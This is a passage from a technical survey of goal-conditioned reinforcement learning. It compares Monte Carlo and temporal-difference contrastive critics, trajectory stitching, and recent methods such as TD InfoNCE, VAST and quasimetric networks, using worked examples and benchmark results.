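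Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, argue for one step in a more ambitious setting. They start from forward–backward representation learning (FB), which trains on data without rewards and is meant to supply a good policy for any reward specified later. FB learns one set of vectors, F, for present states and actions and another, B, for future ones. Much like a contrastive critic, their inner product estimates how much more likely a future is after the present state and action than it is overall. Another vector, z, selects a policy, which takes the action with the largest inner product of F and z. F also has to predict the futures this policy produces, so whenever F changes, the policy and the futures F is supposed to predict change too.

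One-step FB avoids the circular dependence between F and the policy being trained by predicting only the behavior policy's futures. It removes z from the input of F and takes the next action in each training target from the dataset instead of from the policy being trained. Given a reward, the method computes z as the reward-weighted average of B over the data. The inner product of F and z is then the behavior policy's Q-value for that reward. The method uses this Q-value for one step of policy improvement, with a behavior-cloning term to keep the policy near the data.

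In a problem with three states, FB still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps, while the one-step version fitted its own target almost exactly within 40,000. That target is easier to fit because it stays fixed. Across ten groups of simulated control tasks, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach report an average performance gain of 24% without further training, although in their results table the average is 1.4 times that of FB. The score rose from 246 to 645 on a simulated quadruped but fell from 400 to 379 on a two-legged walker.

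The method was not the best on goal-reaching tasks with direct access to the state. On a cube-moving task, it scored 3, while a method that learns distances between states scored 30. Stopping after one step of policy improvement cannot fully explain the low score, because FB, which takes more than one step, scored only 2. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach suspect that the difficulty comes from giving rewards only at the goal. They also acknowledge that their policies may be suboptimal where finding the best actions takes several rounds of improvement.

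### Repeating the step with new data

An agent that can act in the world can also carry out the second evaluation by following its improved policy and training a new critic on the resulting trajectories. The improved policy is now the behavior policy, so the next greedy step builds on the last. Eysenbach and colleagues describe repeated contrastive learning as an approximate form of policy iteration.

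In the fork, this works only if the agent explores. After the first step it turns right at A every time, so the new data contain no left turns from which to revise the value of left. If it sometimes turns left anyway, it now continues from B to G, and the new trips give a value of 0.9. Old trips can delay the correction. Suppose the critic still trains on the 320 earlier visits to B after a left turn, of which 16 went on to G. Left overtakes right only when more than 90% of the combined trips reach G, which takes over 2,720 new left turns. Discarding old data speeds up the correction but leaves the critic with fewer examples. The agent in the 2022 experiments stored up to a million transitions.

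When an agent pursues several goals, the averaging recurs in every round. Suppose the agent has already learned the best route to each of G and X and receives the two commands equally often. Half of its left turns now end at X, so the pooled value of left for G is 0.45. If the agent has also made a few right turns while exploring, the next critic will value them at 0.81, and an agent that was scoring 0.9 on G will switch to the detour. This harm arises only where trips to different goals pass through the same state and need different actions there. If the agent pursues only one goal, no such averaging occurs, and Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues note that alternating data collection with exact updates then leads to the optimal policy, even for imitation.

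Robotics companies now use a loop of this general form on large models. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) maps camera images and instructions to robot actions. Its training method, RECAP, starts from demonstrations of many tasks and trains a value function alongside the policy. The policy receives an extra input indicating whether an action had a high advantage, meaning it did better than the value function's estimate for that situation. Setting this input to high advantage then shifts the policy toward the better actions in its own experience.

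The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes RECAP as a repeating cycle in which the robot practices, an evaluator labels the attempts and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. It also describes the failed attempts as discarded, which fits poorly with the advantage input, because that input is useful only if the data contain both better and worse actions. RECAP is a large-scale case of repeated improvement with new data, and each round matches the single step analyzed here to the extent that the value function describes the policies that collected the data. Its value function estimates success at an instructed task and does not have to rank actions for every state the robot might be asked to reach, so RECAP does not test contrastive critics.

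## Temporal-difference versions of the contrastive objective

A TD critic can evaluate an improved policy without new trajectories. It takes each recorded step from the old data and predicts what would follow under the improved policy. In *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, Zheng and colleagues applied this idea to the InfoNCE loss and called the result TD InfoNCE.

### Deriving the loss

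Let π be the policy to evaluate. In the Monte Carlo version of InfoNCE, the critic has to pick one real future state, g₁, out of N candidates, where the other N − 1 are random states from the data:

L = −E[ log( e^f(s, a, g₁) / Σ e^f(s, a, gᵢ) ) ], with g₁ drawn from p^π(· | s, a).

If another policy collected the data, the dataset contains no samples from p^π, so g₁ cannot be drawn from it. The derivation avoids this problem in four steps.

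The first step splits the future. With probability 1−γ, the randomly chosen later moment is the very next one, and g₁ is the recorded next state s′. With probability γ it comes later, and g₁ belongs to the future of s′ and a next action a′, which the learner draws from π. The loss splits in the same way:

L = (1−γ) · (loss with g₁ = s′) + γ · (loss with g₁ drawn from p^π(· | s′, a′)).

The first part now needs only a recorded transition. The second part still needs a sample from π's future.

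The second step instead draws g₁ from the random states and weights each draw by w = p^π(g₁ | s′, a′) / p(g₁), a technique called importance sampling. A state that is three times as common in π's future as in the data gets a weight of three, which leaves the average unchanged.

The third step takes the weight from the critic itself. Dividing e^f by its average over random states removes InfoNCE's leftover factor and gives the ratio in w:

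w = e^f(s′, a′, g₁) / [ (1/N) · Σ e^f(s′, a′, gᵢ) ].

The last step stops the gradient, so training treats w as a fixed number. Otherwise the optimizer could lower the loss by moving weight onto states that already score highly at (s, a). This would move the prediction for the next step toward the current one, when training should do the reverse.

The N random states are interchangeable, so averaging over which of them plays the part of g₁ turns the weights into shares that add up to 1. Write S(g | s, a) for the share e^f(s, a, g) / Σ e^f(s, a, gᵢ). The loss for one transition is then

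L = −(1−γ) · log S(s′ | s, a) − γ · Σ S̄(gᵢ | s′, a′) · log S(gᵢ | s, a),

where the bar marks the frozen shares. The first term trains the critic to recognize the next state. The second trains it to spread its scores over random states as it already does one step later.

A complete training round on a batch of N transitions goes as follows.

1. Sample N recorded transitions (s, a, s′), a goal to command for each, and N random future states.
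2. Draw a next action a′ for each s′ from the policy in training, given the commanded goal.
3. Compute the frozen shares with a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the targets from moving too fast.
4. Update the critic with the loss above.
5. Update the policy so that its actions give the commanded goal a high share among the candidate states.

Because step 5 uses shares and not raw scores, the factor c(s, a) cancels there too.

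### The commanded goal and C-learning's binary loss

The critic in this algorithm is f(s, a, h, g), where h is the commanded goal and g is the candidate future state. It estimates how often the policy visits any state g while pursuing h, and the policy update uses only the case g = h. If h were not an input, the critic would average over the commands, as the pooled critic at the fork did.

C-learning manages without the extra input. For each random state g, it draws the next action from the policy commanded to reach that same g, and it maximizes

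A temporal-difference version of the contrastive objective is (1−γ) · log σ(f(s, a, s′)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g))) + γw · log σ(f(s, a, g)), where w = e^f(s′, a′, g).

The next state is a positive example. A random state is a negative example and also a positive one with weight γw. If g cannot be the next state, the best classifier has e^f(s, a, g) equal to the average of γw, which is the discounted ratio from one step later.

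The binary loss scores each candidate separately, so each can have a different command. InfoNCE compares all N candidates within one set of shares, which must describe a single distribution. The optimal values after a left turn at the fork add up to 1.9, and forcing such values to add up to 1 would shrink them by an amount that could differ between actions. Giving the critic the command as an input avoids this because each set of shares then describes one policy pursuing one goal.

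Zheng and colleagues also tested which differences between C-learning and TD InfoNCE affect performance. Neither normalizing C-learning's weights nor training on N² negative examples per batch instead of N made much difference. They attribute TD InfoNCE's better results to the loss itself, which compares candidates with one another.

### Whose action comes next

The next action a′ in the training target determines which policy's value a TD critic estimates. If a′ is the action the demonstrator took at s′, the critic estimates the behavior policy's value, as a Monte Carlo critic does, though often from less data. If a′ comes from the policy being trained, the critic estimates that policy's value.

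To see the effect in the fork, suppose that G makes up a tenth of the random states and that the critic already has the right values at B, 1 for going on to G and 0 for going to X. The score for going on is then e^f = 1/0.1 = 10, so G gets a weight of 10 when the policy goes on and 0 when it doesn't. The new value of turning left is γ times the average weight times p(G). The policy starts as a copy of the demonstrator and shifts toward the higher-scoring action at B. The shift sizes in the table are only illustrative.

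| Critic update | Chance that the policy goes on from B to G | Average weight on G | New value of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 95% | 9.5 | 0.855 |
| 3 | 100% | 10 | 0.9 |

Turning right stays at 0.81, so turning left overtakes it at the second update, even though the dataset has not changed. If the updates used the demonstrator's own next actions, every later row would be the same as the first.

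Even with those actions, a TD critic can mix groups of trajectories as a memoryless policy would. In the extended fork, 5% of the trajectories from A and 95% of those from E go on to G. The recorded next action at B distinguishes the two groups, because it comes from the same trajectory as the step before it. If the groups met one step earlier, at a state M, the Monte Carlo value of the step from A to M would be 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.0405. A TD critic would learn the value of the step from M to B from both groups together, so its value for the step from A to M would be 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405.

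### What the convergence proof assumes

Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and a finite table of states and actions, repeated TD InfoNCE updates lead to the policy's true future-state distribution. Each round replaces the current estimate p̂ by

(1−γ) · P(s′ = g | s, a) + γ · E[ p̂(g | s′, a′) ].

If two estimates differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after one round, so every initial estimate converges to the same limit. Shrinking an error to 1% of its size takes up to 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and up to 459 at γ = 0.99. Once the values are exact, the policy-improvement argument from *C-Learning* applies, and alternating evaluation and improvement leads to the optimal policy for each goal.

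The proof assumes known transition probabilities, a known distribution of random states, and an exact solution of the optimization problem in every round. It also replaces the sum over N candidates with an exact average, so it covers a slightly different loss from the one used in training. Zheng and colleagues leave the difference between the two losses as an open question. Each round can correct estimates only for state–action pairs that occur in the data. Myers and colleagues instead seek optimal values by constraining learned distances.

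### Predicting the same policy from less data

Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy on a five-by-five grid, where the true probabilities can be computed. A policy that chose uniformly among five actions collected the data, and the critics had to predict future states under that same policy. They used the average absolute error over all combinations of state, action and future state.

The TD methods made smaller errors than the Monte Carlo method. In tests on datasets of 1,000 to 10 million transitions, TD InfoNCE needed 6,500 transitions to match the Monte Carlo critic's accuracy at 10 million, about 1,500 times less data. It matched the accuracy of C-learning with 130 times less data and that of Dayan's successor representation with almost 20 times less. A Monte Carlo critic learns about a step only from trajectories that contain it, while a TD critic also uses what it has learned from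 other trajectories about the states that follow.

The figure of 1,500 is specific to this set-up, in which every method received 50,000 training steps regardless of dataset size. The ratio also depends on the accuracy at which the methods are compared. On a similar grid with 10,000 recorded steps, Eysenbach and colleagues found in *C-Learning* that the Monte Carlo and TD versions of their binary loss did about equally well when the data came from the same policy they were predicting.

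Both grid tests kept the policy the same, so they measure efficiency, not which policy's value the critic can learn. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this separately with two randomly generated policies, one to collect the data and the other as the target of prediction. The TD version was clearly more accurate than the Monte Carlo version, which had no way to represent the second policy. This result is more direct evidence that TD learning can remove the dependence on the behavior policy.

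### Finding a rare shortcut

In another experiment on their grid, Zheng and colleagues recorded trajectories between one start and one goal, with 95% following a long path and 5% a short one. After training on this data, the TD InfoNCE agent took the short path and the Monte Carlo agent took the long one. They got the same result with other starts and goals. In a companion test, only the TD agent could join pieces of different trajectories.

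The shortcut test resembles the fork, except that trajectories that start down the short path presumably complete it. At the fork, the demonstrator rarely finishes the short route after starting it. If the shortcut takes four steps and the long path ten, their first steps have behavior values of 0.729 and 0.387 at γ = 0.9, no matter how rarely the demonstrator chose the shortcut. A perfectly trained Monte Carlo critic would therefore rank the shortcut first, and a single greedy step would find it.

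The Monte Carlo agent's failure must therefore come mostly from imperfect training on few examples, not from the definition of the behavior value. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as an advantage in data efficiency. In a sharper test, the demonstrator would often start down the short path but abandon it 95% of the time, so that a Monte Carlo critic would fail even with more data.

### Results on AntMaze

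The table compares the two kinds of critic on a larger problem, the offline AntMaze tasks. It gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Maze and dataset | Monte Carlo | TD InfoNCE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.8 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 1.2 | +5.1 |
| Small, diverse | 77.6 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.3 | +14.1 |
| Medium, play | 72.6 ± 2.9 | 86.8 ± 1.7 | +14.2 |
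| Medium, diverse | 71.5 ± 1.3 | 82.0 ± 3.4 | +10.5 |
| Large, play | 48.6 ± 4.4 | 47.0 ± 2.5 | −1.6 |
| Large, diverse | 54.1 ± 5.5 | 55.6 ± 3.6 | +1.5 |

The gain is large on the medium mazes and absent on the large ones, where both differences are well within the spread of the runs. Long routes might increase the gain because they leave a demonstrator more room to wander off, but they also need longer chains of predictions built on predictions, and errors in these chains may cancel the benefit. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

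Some of the gain on the smaller mazes may also come from differences other than TD learning. Zheng and colleagues took the Monte Carlo results from the 2022 paper instead of rerunning the method, and they used larger networks for their own. Their cloning term also penalizes squared distance from the recorded action, while the earlier one used the action's log probability.

### Errors in the training targets

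The price of TD learning is that the critic's errors feed back into its training targets. If every update adds an error of up to ε to the target, the errors can build up to

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

An error of 0.01 per update can grow to 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and to 1 at γ = 0.99, which is the entire range of the values in a finite problem. These are worst cases, in which the errors all have the same sign, as they tend to when an improving policy selects actions whose values are overestimated.

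The importance weights are another source of error. If a goal makes up one in a thousand random states and the policy reliably reaches it, the correct weight is close to 1,000, and most batches contain no example of the goal. *C-Learning* reports that such weights make training noisy, and caps them at 20 when predicting the motion of simulated walking robots. The normalized weights of TD InfoNCE cannot exceed N, the number of candidates, which limits the noise but biases the estimate when the batch is small.

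The greatest difficulty with a fixed dataset is that the policy being trained may choose an action a′ that is not in the data. A wrong score for such an action affects only the policy update when the critic is Monte Carlo, but a TD critic also uses that score in the targets for actions that are in the data.

Huang and colleagues instead evaluate a new policy by simulating its trajectories in a learned model of the transitions and training a contrastive critic on the simulated futures. They prove that the optimal critic then gives the policy's value in the model, without bootstrapping (training on the critic's own predictions). Errors in the model can therefore make the value estimate wrong. In the walking-robot tests in *C-Learning*, a model trained to predict one step ahead was accurate over short horizons but deteriorated over long ones, while both contrastive critics stayed accurate.

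### The pull back toward the data

Most methods control these errors by keeping the learner close to the recorded behavior, which brings back some of the dependence that TD learning was supposed to remove.

One remedy is to combine the TD and Monte Carlo losses. On the object-pushing and drawer-opening tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the TD loss of C-learning a weight of 0.6 and the Monte Carlo loss 0.4. The mixture was crucial on some of the robot-arm tasks and made no difference on many others. The optimal critic for such a mixture is a weighted average of the two targets. At the fork, the value of left would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.558, and the agent would go back to taking the detour. The TD loss would need a weight of almost 0.9 to keep left ahead of right. In Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, the Monte Carlo part of the mixture improved because the agent kept collecting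 data as it improved, but this would not happen on a fixed dataset.

The other common remedy is the behavior-cloning term in the policy update, which Zheng and colleagues also used on AntMaze. This term compares the policy's action with the recorded action for goals that the trajectory later reached. It is harmless at B, because every recorded trajectory that reached G from B took the correct action at B. At A, it favors the detour, because if the data contain equally many left and right turns there, about 95% of the discounted examples of reaching G began with a right turn.

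Although the critic no longer depends on the demonstrator, the agent still does, because even a small cloning term can outweigh an exact critic. In the offline objective of the 2022 method, λ is the weight of the cloning term. The critic now scores left higher by only log(0.9/0.81) ≈ 0.105. At λ = 0.1, the best policy under this objective turns left just 21% of the time. It turns left more than half the time only when λ is below about 0.056.

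### TD learning that keeps the behavior value

Some recent work uses TD InfoNCE for its efficiency and deliberately leaves the policy in the estimate unchanged. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (Ki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains robots from video in which only 5% or 1% of the trajectories include the robot's actions. For the rest, a network infers a latent action, a code for what changed between an image and the one three steps later. A second network learns from the labeled trajectories to translate these codes into motor commands. The videos may include failed attempts, since a failure still shows how the surroundings respond.

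LAPIS trains a TD InfoNCE critic that always uses the latent action inferred from the recording as the next action, so the critic estimates the value of the behavior policy. LAPIS then trains a policy to imitate only the recorded transitions that score above a learned threshold for the goal, which amounts to one cautious step of policy improvement.

The caution is justified because many latent actions are impossible in a given state. In a task with one cube, a search found no close physical counterpart in another state for 73% of the codes taken from one state. When Ki and colleagues weakened the cloning term of a policy that maximized the critic directly, its codes moved away from those in the data, the robot's motion matched the codes less well, and its success rate fell sharply. On the one-cube task with 5% labels, direct maximization succeeded in about 5% of attempts and LAPIS in 62%,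 with the same critic and the same type of policy network.

The critic's raw score still contains the factor c(s, a), which could reorder the actions. To check its effect, Ki and colleagues estimated the factor and removed it. Thresholding either score gave the same decision for about 90% of transitions, so the factor did limited harm here, although the loss does not guarantee this.

Replacing the critic with one trained by implicit Q-learning, whose targets favor the better recorded actions over the average one, lowered success in ten of twelve comparisons and left it about the same in the other two. Estimating a value higher than the behavior policy's therefore did not improve results here, but the two critics were also trained with different losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of value.

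How far the policy should follow the critic varied with the task. Ki and colleagues sampled several latent actions from an imitation policy and took the one with the highest score. With the same critic, this raised success on a medium-sized maze from 49% to 89% but lowered it on the one-cube task from 62% to 33%.

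## Reaching goals that no single trajectory reached

At the fork, a few recorded trajectories went from A through B to G. In other datasets, no trajectory connects the start with the goal. Suppose half the trajectories go from s1 through a junction, w, to g1, and the other half go from s2 through w to g2. Each leg takes one step, and the agent stays at a goal once it arrives. An agent could go from s1 to g2 in two steps, but no recorded trajectory does. To plan this route, the agent has to join the start of one trajectory to the end of another, which researchers call stitching.

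The table shows the value of the step from s1 to w for reaching g2, at γ = 0.9. This value depends on which policy chooses the action at w.

| Estimate | Action at w | Value for reaching g2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | The one recorded in the same trajectory | 0 |
| TD, recorded next action | The one recorded in the same trajectory | 0 |
| TD, next action redrawn from the average behavior policy | Toward g1 or g2, with equal probability | 0.45 |
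| TD, goal-seeking policy | Always toward g2 | 0.9 |

Every trajectory from s1 ends at g1, so a Monte Carlo critic is never trained with g2 as a positive example for this step, however much data it has. Redrawing the action at w from the average policy gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This stitches trajectories together without optimizing the policy, because the average policy is as likely to go to the wrong goal as to the right one. Policy improvement raises the estimate further, to 0.9.

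TD learning with the recorded next action would also connect s1 with g2 if the two groups met one step before w, as in the extended fork.

One greedy step on the Monte Carlo critic does not help at s1. The critic correctly ranks the actions at w, but from s1 it gives every action a value of 0 for reaching g2, so greedy action selection does not favor going to w.

### Three meanings of stitching

Ghugare and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "stitching" for three different abilities: finding a good path that is rare in the data, evaluating and improving a policy other than the one that collected the data, and reaching a goal from a start that never appears in the same trajectory. TD learning that only averages over the behavior policy's actions can find rare paths and connect starts and goals that never appear together, but it does not improve the policy. More data from the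 same demonstrators can make up for a weakness at finding rare paths, but it will not contain a trajectory from a start to a goal if the demonstrators never connect the two.

Zheng and colleagues tested the ability to find rare paths in their shortcut experiment and to connect unseen start-goal pairs in a companion experiment. For the second, they recorded 20,000 steps of Z-shaped trajectories across a small grid, then asked the agents to reach goals on the same edge as the start, which no trajectory had done. After 50,000 training steps, the TD InfoNCE agent joined parts of different trajectories into C-shaped routes, while the Monte Carlo agent failed. This result agrees with the crossing example. But the TD agent also used a goal-seeking policy in its targets, so the experiment does not show how much an average policy would have achieved.

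### Why imitation misses unseen pairs

In their study of outcome-conditioned imitation, Ghugare and colleagues treat stitching as a generalization problem. In the crossing example, the training data pair s1 only with g1 and s2 only with g2, but the memoryless policy cloned from those data would produce all four pairs equally often. A learner that always succeeds on the pairs it has seen and never on the others would score 100% on the training distribution and 50% on the cloned policy's distribution. They call the ability to close this gap combinatorial generalization.

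The usual guarantees of supervised learning cover new examples from the training distribution, but not pairs that have zero probability under it. A larger dataset from the same demonstrators would still contain none of these pairs.

Testing this required new datasets, because Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs in the maze datasets of D4RL, a widely used benchmark, already appear in the training data. The AntMaze scores in the earlier comparisons come from D4RL, so they are weak evidence about stitching. In the new datasets, each demonstrator stays within one region of a maze, and the test requires a route from one region to another. Two imitation methods struggled. RvS uses an ordinary feedforward network, while Decision Transformer also takes the preceding states and actions as input. Giving Decision Transformer ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers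 had no effect.

To fix this, Ghugare and colleagues create the missing pairs. They first group all recorded states into clusters of nearby states. They then replace the goal in a random share of the training examples as follows.

1. Draw a state s, its recorded action a and a later state g from one trajectory.
2. Pick a random state from the same cluster as g, often from another trajectory.
3. Pick a new goal from later in that other trajectory.
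4. Train the policy to take action a in state s when commanded to reach the new goal.

In the crossing example, g is sometimes w. Half of the matching states then come from trajectories that started at s2. For these, the new goal is g2, so the policy learns to go from s1 to w when its goal is g2. This augmentation raised success on five of six maze tasks. With images as input, it helped RvS on all four tasks and Decision Transformer on three of four. The largest improvement was a factor of 2.5.

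Augmenting the positive examples of a contrastive critic in the same way would raise the estimate above zero, but not to 0.45. At γ = 0.9, the future state drawn after the step from s1 is w only 10% of the time, and half of those draws switch to a trajectory from s2. Even if every draw went through the augmentation, the critic would estimate only 0.05. It would then rank w above a dead end, but could rank it below a long detour.

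The method also needs a distance that reflects which states the agent can move between. Straight-line distance worked surprisingly well, even between images, but if a cluster spanned a thin wall, the method would join trajectories that the agent cannot move between. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) raises this problem of unreachable goals and instead proposes supervised learning that also maximizes the probability of reaching the goal.

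### When trajectories never meet

The crossing example assumes that both groups pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that this rarely happens outside small problems. An ant walking on a sheet of paper often crosses its own path, but a fly in a room almost never does. When states have many dimensions, TD learning also depends on the network treating nearby states alike. The paper therefore distinguishes three situations.

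| Situation | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No stitching | Complete trajectories from starts to goals | A new start and goal of the same kind |
| Exact stitching | Trajectories from s to w and from w to g, but none from s to g | From s to g |
| Generalized stitching | Trajectories from s to w′ and from w″ to g, with no shared waypoint | From s to g |

A test can also be closed or open. In a closed test, the agent can solve the task while staying in states that occur in the training data. In an open test, the agent is likely to leave those states, so a failure may come from unfamiliar states rather than an inability to stitch.

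Bortkiewicz and colleagues test stitching on a grid where an agent picks up boxes and puts them down at target positions. In the Quarters task, which tests exact stitching, the boxes start together in one quarter of a six-by-six board. The agent must move them to an adjacent quarter during training and to the diagonally opposite quarter in the test. In the Few-to-Many task, which tests generalized stitching, some boxes are already on their targets during training, but in the test the agent must move all of them. They classify Few-to-Many as closed because every state the agent needs occurs in training and only the combination of state and goal is new.

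They compared the 2022 form of contrastive reinforcement learning, which is Monte Carlo, with Monte Carlo and TD versions of C-learning and of a deep Q-network (DQN). DQN, a standard method, learns Q-values from rewards. In these experiments, the reward was 1 when all the boxes were in place. Each agent collected 500 million transitions, and each experiment used five random seeds.

### What the box tests found

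On Quarters with one box, the TD version of DQN was nearly perfect in both training and testing. The contrastive method and Monte Carlo C-learning did much worse in testing than in training. With more boxes, DQN was the only method that had any real success in testing, but its success rate fell steadily to 0% with four boxes.

A count of box positions suggests why. If training trajectories keep the boxes within the starting quarter and the adjacent target quarter, they can include at most the share of all possible arrangements given in the table.

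| Boxes | Possible arrangements | Share that fits the training task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 20% |

The test is effectively closed with one box, but with four, an agent that carries one box to the diagonal quarter too early creates an arrangement unlike any in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw more such failures as the number of boxes grew. DQN therefore collapses partly because it copes poorly with unfamiliar states. The one-box result compares the two kinds of learning more cleanly, and it favors TD.

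In Few-to-Many, by contrast, most methods did only slightly worse in the test than in training when the five-by-five board had three boxes, one of them already in place during training. The TD version of DQN had almost no gap between training and test. The Monte Carlo version performed poorly, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute to weak exploration. The contrastive method also did well in a four-box test after training that required it to move only three.

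Bortkiewicz and colleagues then enlarged the critics from two layers of 256 units to two blocks, each with four layers of 1,024 units. This raised test success and narrowed the gap between training and testing for both Monte Carlo and TD methods. The contrastive method, Monte Carlo DQN and TD C-learning gained the most. They conclude that Monte Carlo methods can stitch and that network size matters more than the choice between Monte Carlo and TD learning.

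The evidence for the second claim is narrow. The experiments tested larger critics only on Few-to-Many, where Monte Carlo methods already did well, and not on Quarters, where TD had its clearest advantage. The larger critics also had shortcut connections between layers and a different activation function, so size may not explain the whole improvement. A 2026 version of the paper, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, claims more cautiously that Monte Carlo methods "often" stitch and that TD's advantage narrows as networks grow.

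Few-to-Many may also require less stitching than its design suggests. Bortkiewicz and colleagues reason that agents never move all three boxes in training, because they need to move only two. But the rules allow them to pick up the third, and they always act partly at random, about as much as if choosing evenly among three of the six actions. A contrastive critic's positive examples come from where the boxes actually went, so some may show all three boxes moving.

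A quasimetric obeys the triangle inequality but allows the distance between two states to depend on the direction of travel. When a quasimetric replaced the contrastive method's distance, the method learned more slowly, succeeded less often and had a wider gap on both board sizes with three boxes. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suspect that the extra flexibility hurt performance because every move in this problem takes as long to undo as to make. The result is therefore weak evidence about problems with one-way moves.

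### What a network adds to the table

A table with a separate entry for each state, action and goal would contain the zero in the crossing example. A network uses shared parameters to compute all its scores, so changing one score also changes others. Both w and g2 follow s2 in the data, so training pulls the vectors ψ(w) and ψ(g2) toward φ(s2, a), and therefore toward each other. Training also pulls φ(s1, a) toward ψ(w), which can bring φ(s1, a) closer to ψ(g2). The critic may then give g2 a fairly high score from s1, although g2 never followed s1 in the data.

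The negative examples have the opposite effect. Nearly half of all future states in the data are g2, so g2 is often sampled as a negative example for s1. The optimal score for this pair is log 0, or minus infinity, and a network that fits the loss better will give it a lower score. In a problem this small, a Monte Carlo critic can stitch only because of a fitting error, though the error is useful here.

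In a large problem, the network relies more on generalization. Four boxes on 36 squares allow about 3.5 billion pairs of present and future arrangements, so even 500 million transitions leave most pairs unseen, both as positives and as negatives. If the network learns that each misplaced box adds a few steps, it can extend that rule from two boxes to three. But it will fail the Quarters test if it learns that boxes never reach the diagonal quarter, however well it fits the training data. The methods' results on the two tasks are consistent with this explanation, although Bortkiewicz and colleagues did not test it directly.

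The pattern a critic learns can also be wrong. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) compared critics in a maze where the agent must first move away from its goal. A four-layer critic gave high scores to states at a short straight-line distance from the goal, even with a wall in between, while a 64-layer critic's scores followed the shape of the maze.

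Even a useful guess of this kind is not the value of any particular policy. The TD estimates of 0.45 and 0.9 have definite meanings because the learner specifies which policy acts at w. The Monte Carlo loss pushes the estimate toward 0, so any other number a network outputs comes from its architecture and training.

### From self-collected data to a fixed dataset

The agents in the box experiments collected new data as they learned, which lets a Monte Carlo critic learn about a connection directly once the agent has made the trip. If an agent at s1 wanders to g2 even once, the data includes that pair, and the agent can repeat the trip and make it common. An offline critic can't gain new pairs this way because its dataset is fixed.

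Wang and colleagues found signs of stitching in agents that collected their own data. They trained a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most three units apart, then tested it on goals farther away. With four network layers, the robot reached only the easiest goal, four units from the start. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the hardest goal. As in the box tests, the limit applied to the assigned tasks, and the robot could still wander farther during training.

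Another of their experiments separates the effect of network depth from that of data quality. One agent, the collector, gathered all the data, while a deep network and a shallow one learned from that data without acting. When the collector was a deep network that explored widely, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow and explored poorly, both learners did badly. Depth therefore helped even a learner that did not choose its own data, but only when the data covered enough of the problem. Neither case was fully offline, because the collector kept improving and adding new trajectories.

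The benefit mostly disappeared on fixed datasets. Wang and colleagues increased the depth of contrastive networks from four to 64 layers on three tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-reaching. Performance fell sharply on two tasks and rose slightly on the third, a maze dataset designed to require stitching. Four layers still often did best when they deepened only the critic or started its last layers with very small weights.

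These results give little support for extending the claim about scale to offline learning. If the demonstrators never connect a start with a goal, and training uses that pair as a negative example, there is no clear reason why a larger Monte Carlo critic would estimate its value more accurately. Large offline critics may still be able to stitch, since the larger networks may have overfitted or been harder to train, and the slight gain came on the dataset where stitching matters most.

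### Value stitching in 2026

Newer offline methods make the joining step explicit. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, introduce VAST, which learns from rewards and does not use a contrastive critic. It trains a function G(s, s⁺, k) to predict the discounted reward collected on the way from s to s⁺ in exactly k steps. The training targets come partly from recorded segments, as in Monte Carlo learning, and partly from a rule that the two parts of a segment must add up to the whole. VAST then chooses both the length of the next segment and the state where it ends:

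V(s) = max over k and s⁺ of [ G(s, s⁺, k) + γ^k · V(s⁺) ].

In the crossing example, with a reward for being at g2, VAST can end the first segment at w and the second at g2. It therefore gets the optimal value of 0.9, although no trajectory makes the whole trip. Choosing each segment's length also limits how often VAST builds one prediction on another, which is how TD errors accumulate. On 50 OGBench tasks, VAST matched or outperformed methods with fixed-length segments, with the largest gains on long, complex tasks.

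When chance affects where an action leads, taking the maximum over states the agent could reach can overestimate the action's value, because a lucky outcome can count as if the agent had chosen it.

*Transitive RL* (Park et al., 2026) presents a divide-and-conquer method for offline goal-reaching that computes the value of a long route from the values of its parts. In principle, the number of successive predictions grows with the logarithm of the route's length, so a route of 1,024 steps needs about ten, compared with about a thousand for one-step TD learning. Park and colleagues report the best results among offline goal-conditioned methods on difficult long tasks.

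Both methods reduce the error that makes TD learning unreliable over long distances. However, they still stitch by combining the values of separate segments with dynamic programming, the principle behind TD learning, rather than relying on the network's generalization. Their success therefore does not show that a purely Monte Carlo critic can connect s1 with g2.

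## Triangle inequalities and optimal goal distances

VAST and Transitive RL join routes by combining the values of their parts during training. Another family of methods builds the triangle inequality into the network's architecture, so every distance the network can produce satisfies it.

The rule is the triangle inequality. If d(s, g) is the smallest number of steps from s to g, then for every state w

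d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

because going through w is one way of reaching g. Besides obeying this inequality, a quasimetric is never negative and gives zero from a state to itself. It can still depend on direction: walking up a hill might take five minutes and walking down only two.

### Building the inequality into a network

A common design, the Metric Residual Network (MRN), maps each state x to two vectors, h(x) and e(x), and computes

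d(x, y) = max(0, largest of h_i(x) − h_i(y)) + ‖e(x) − e(y)‖.

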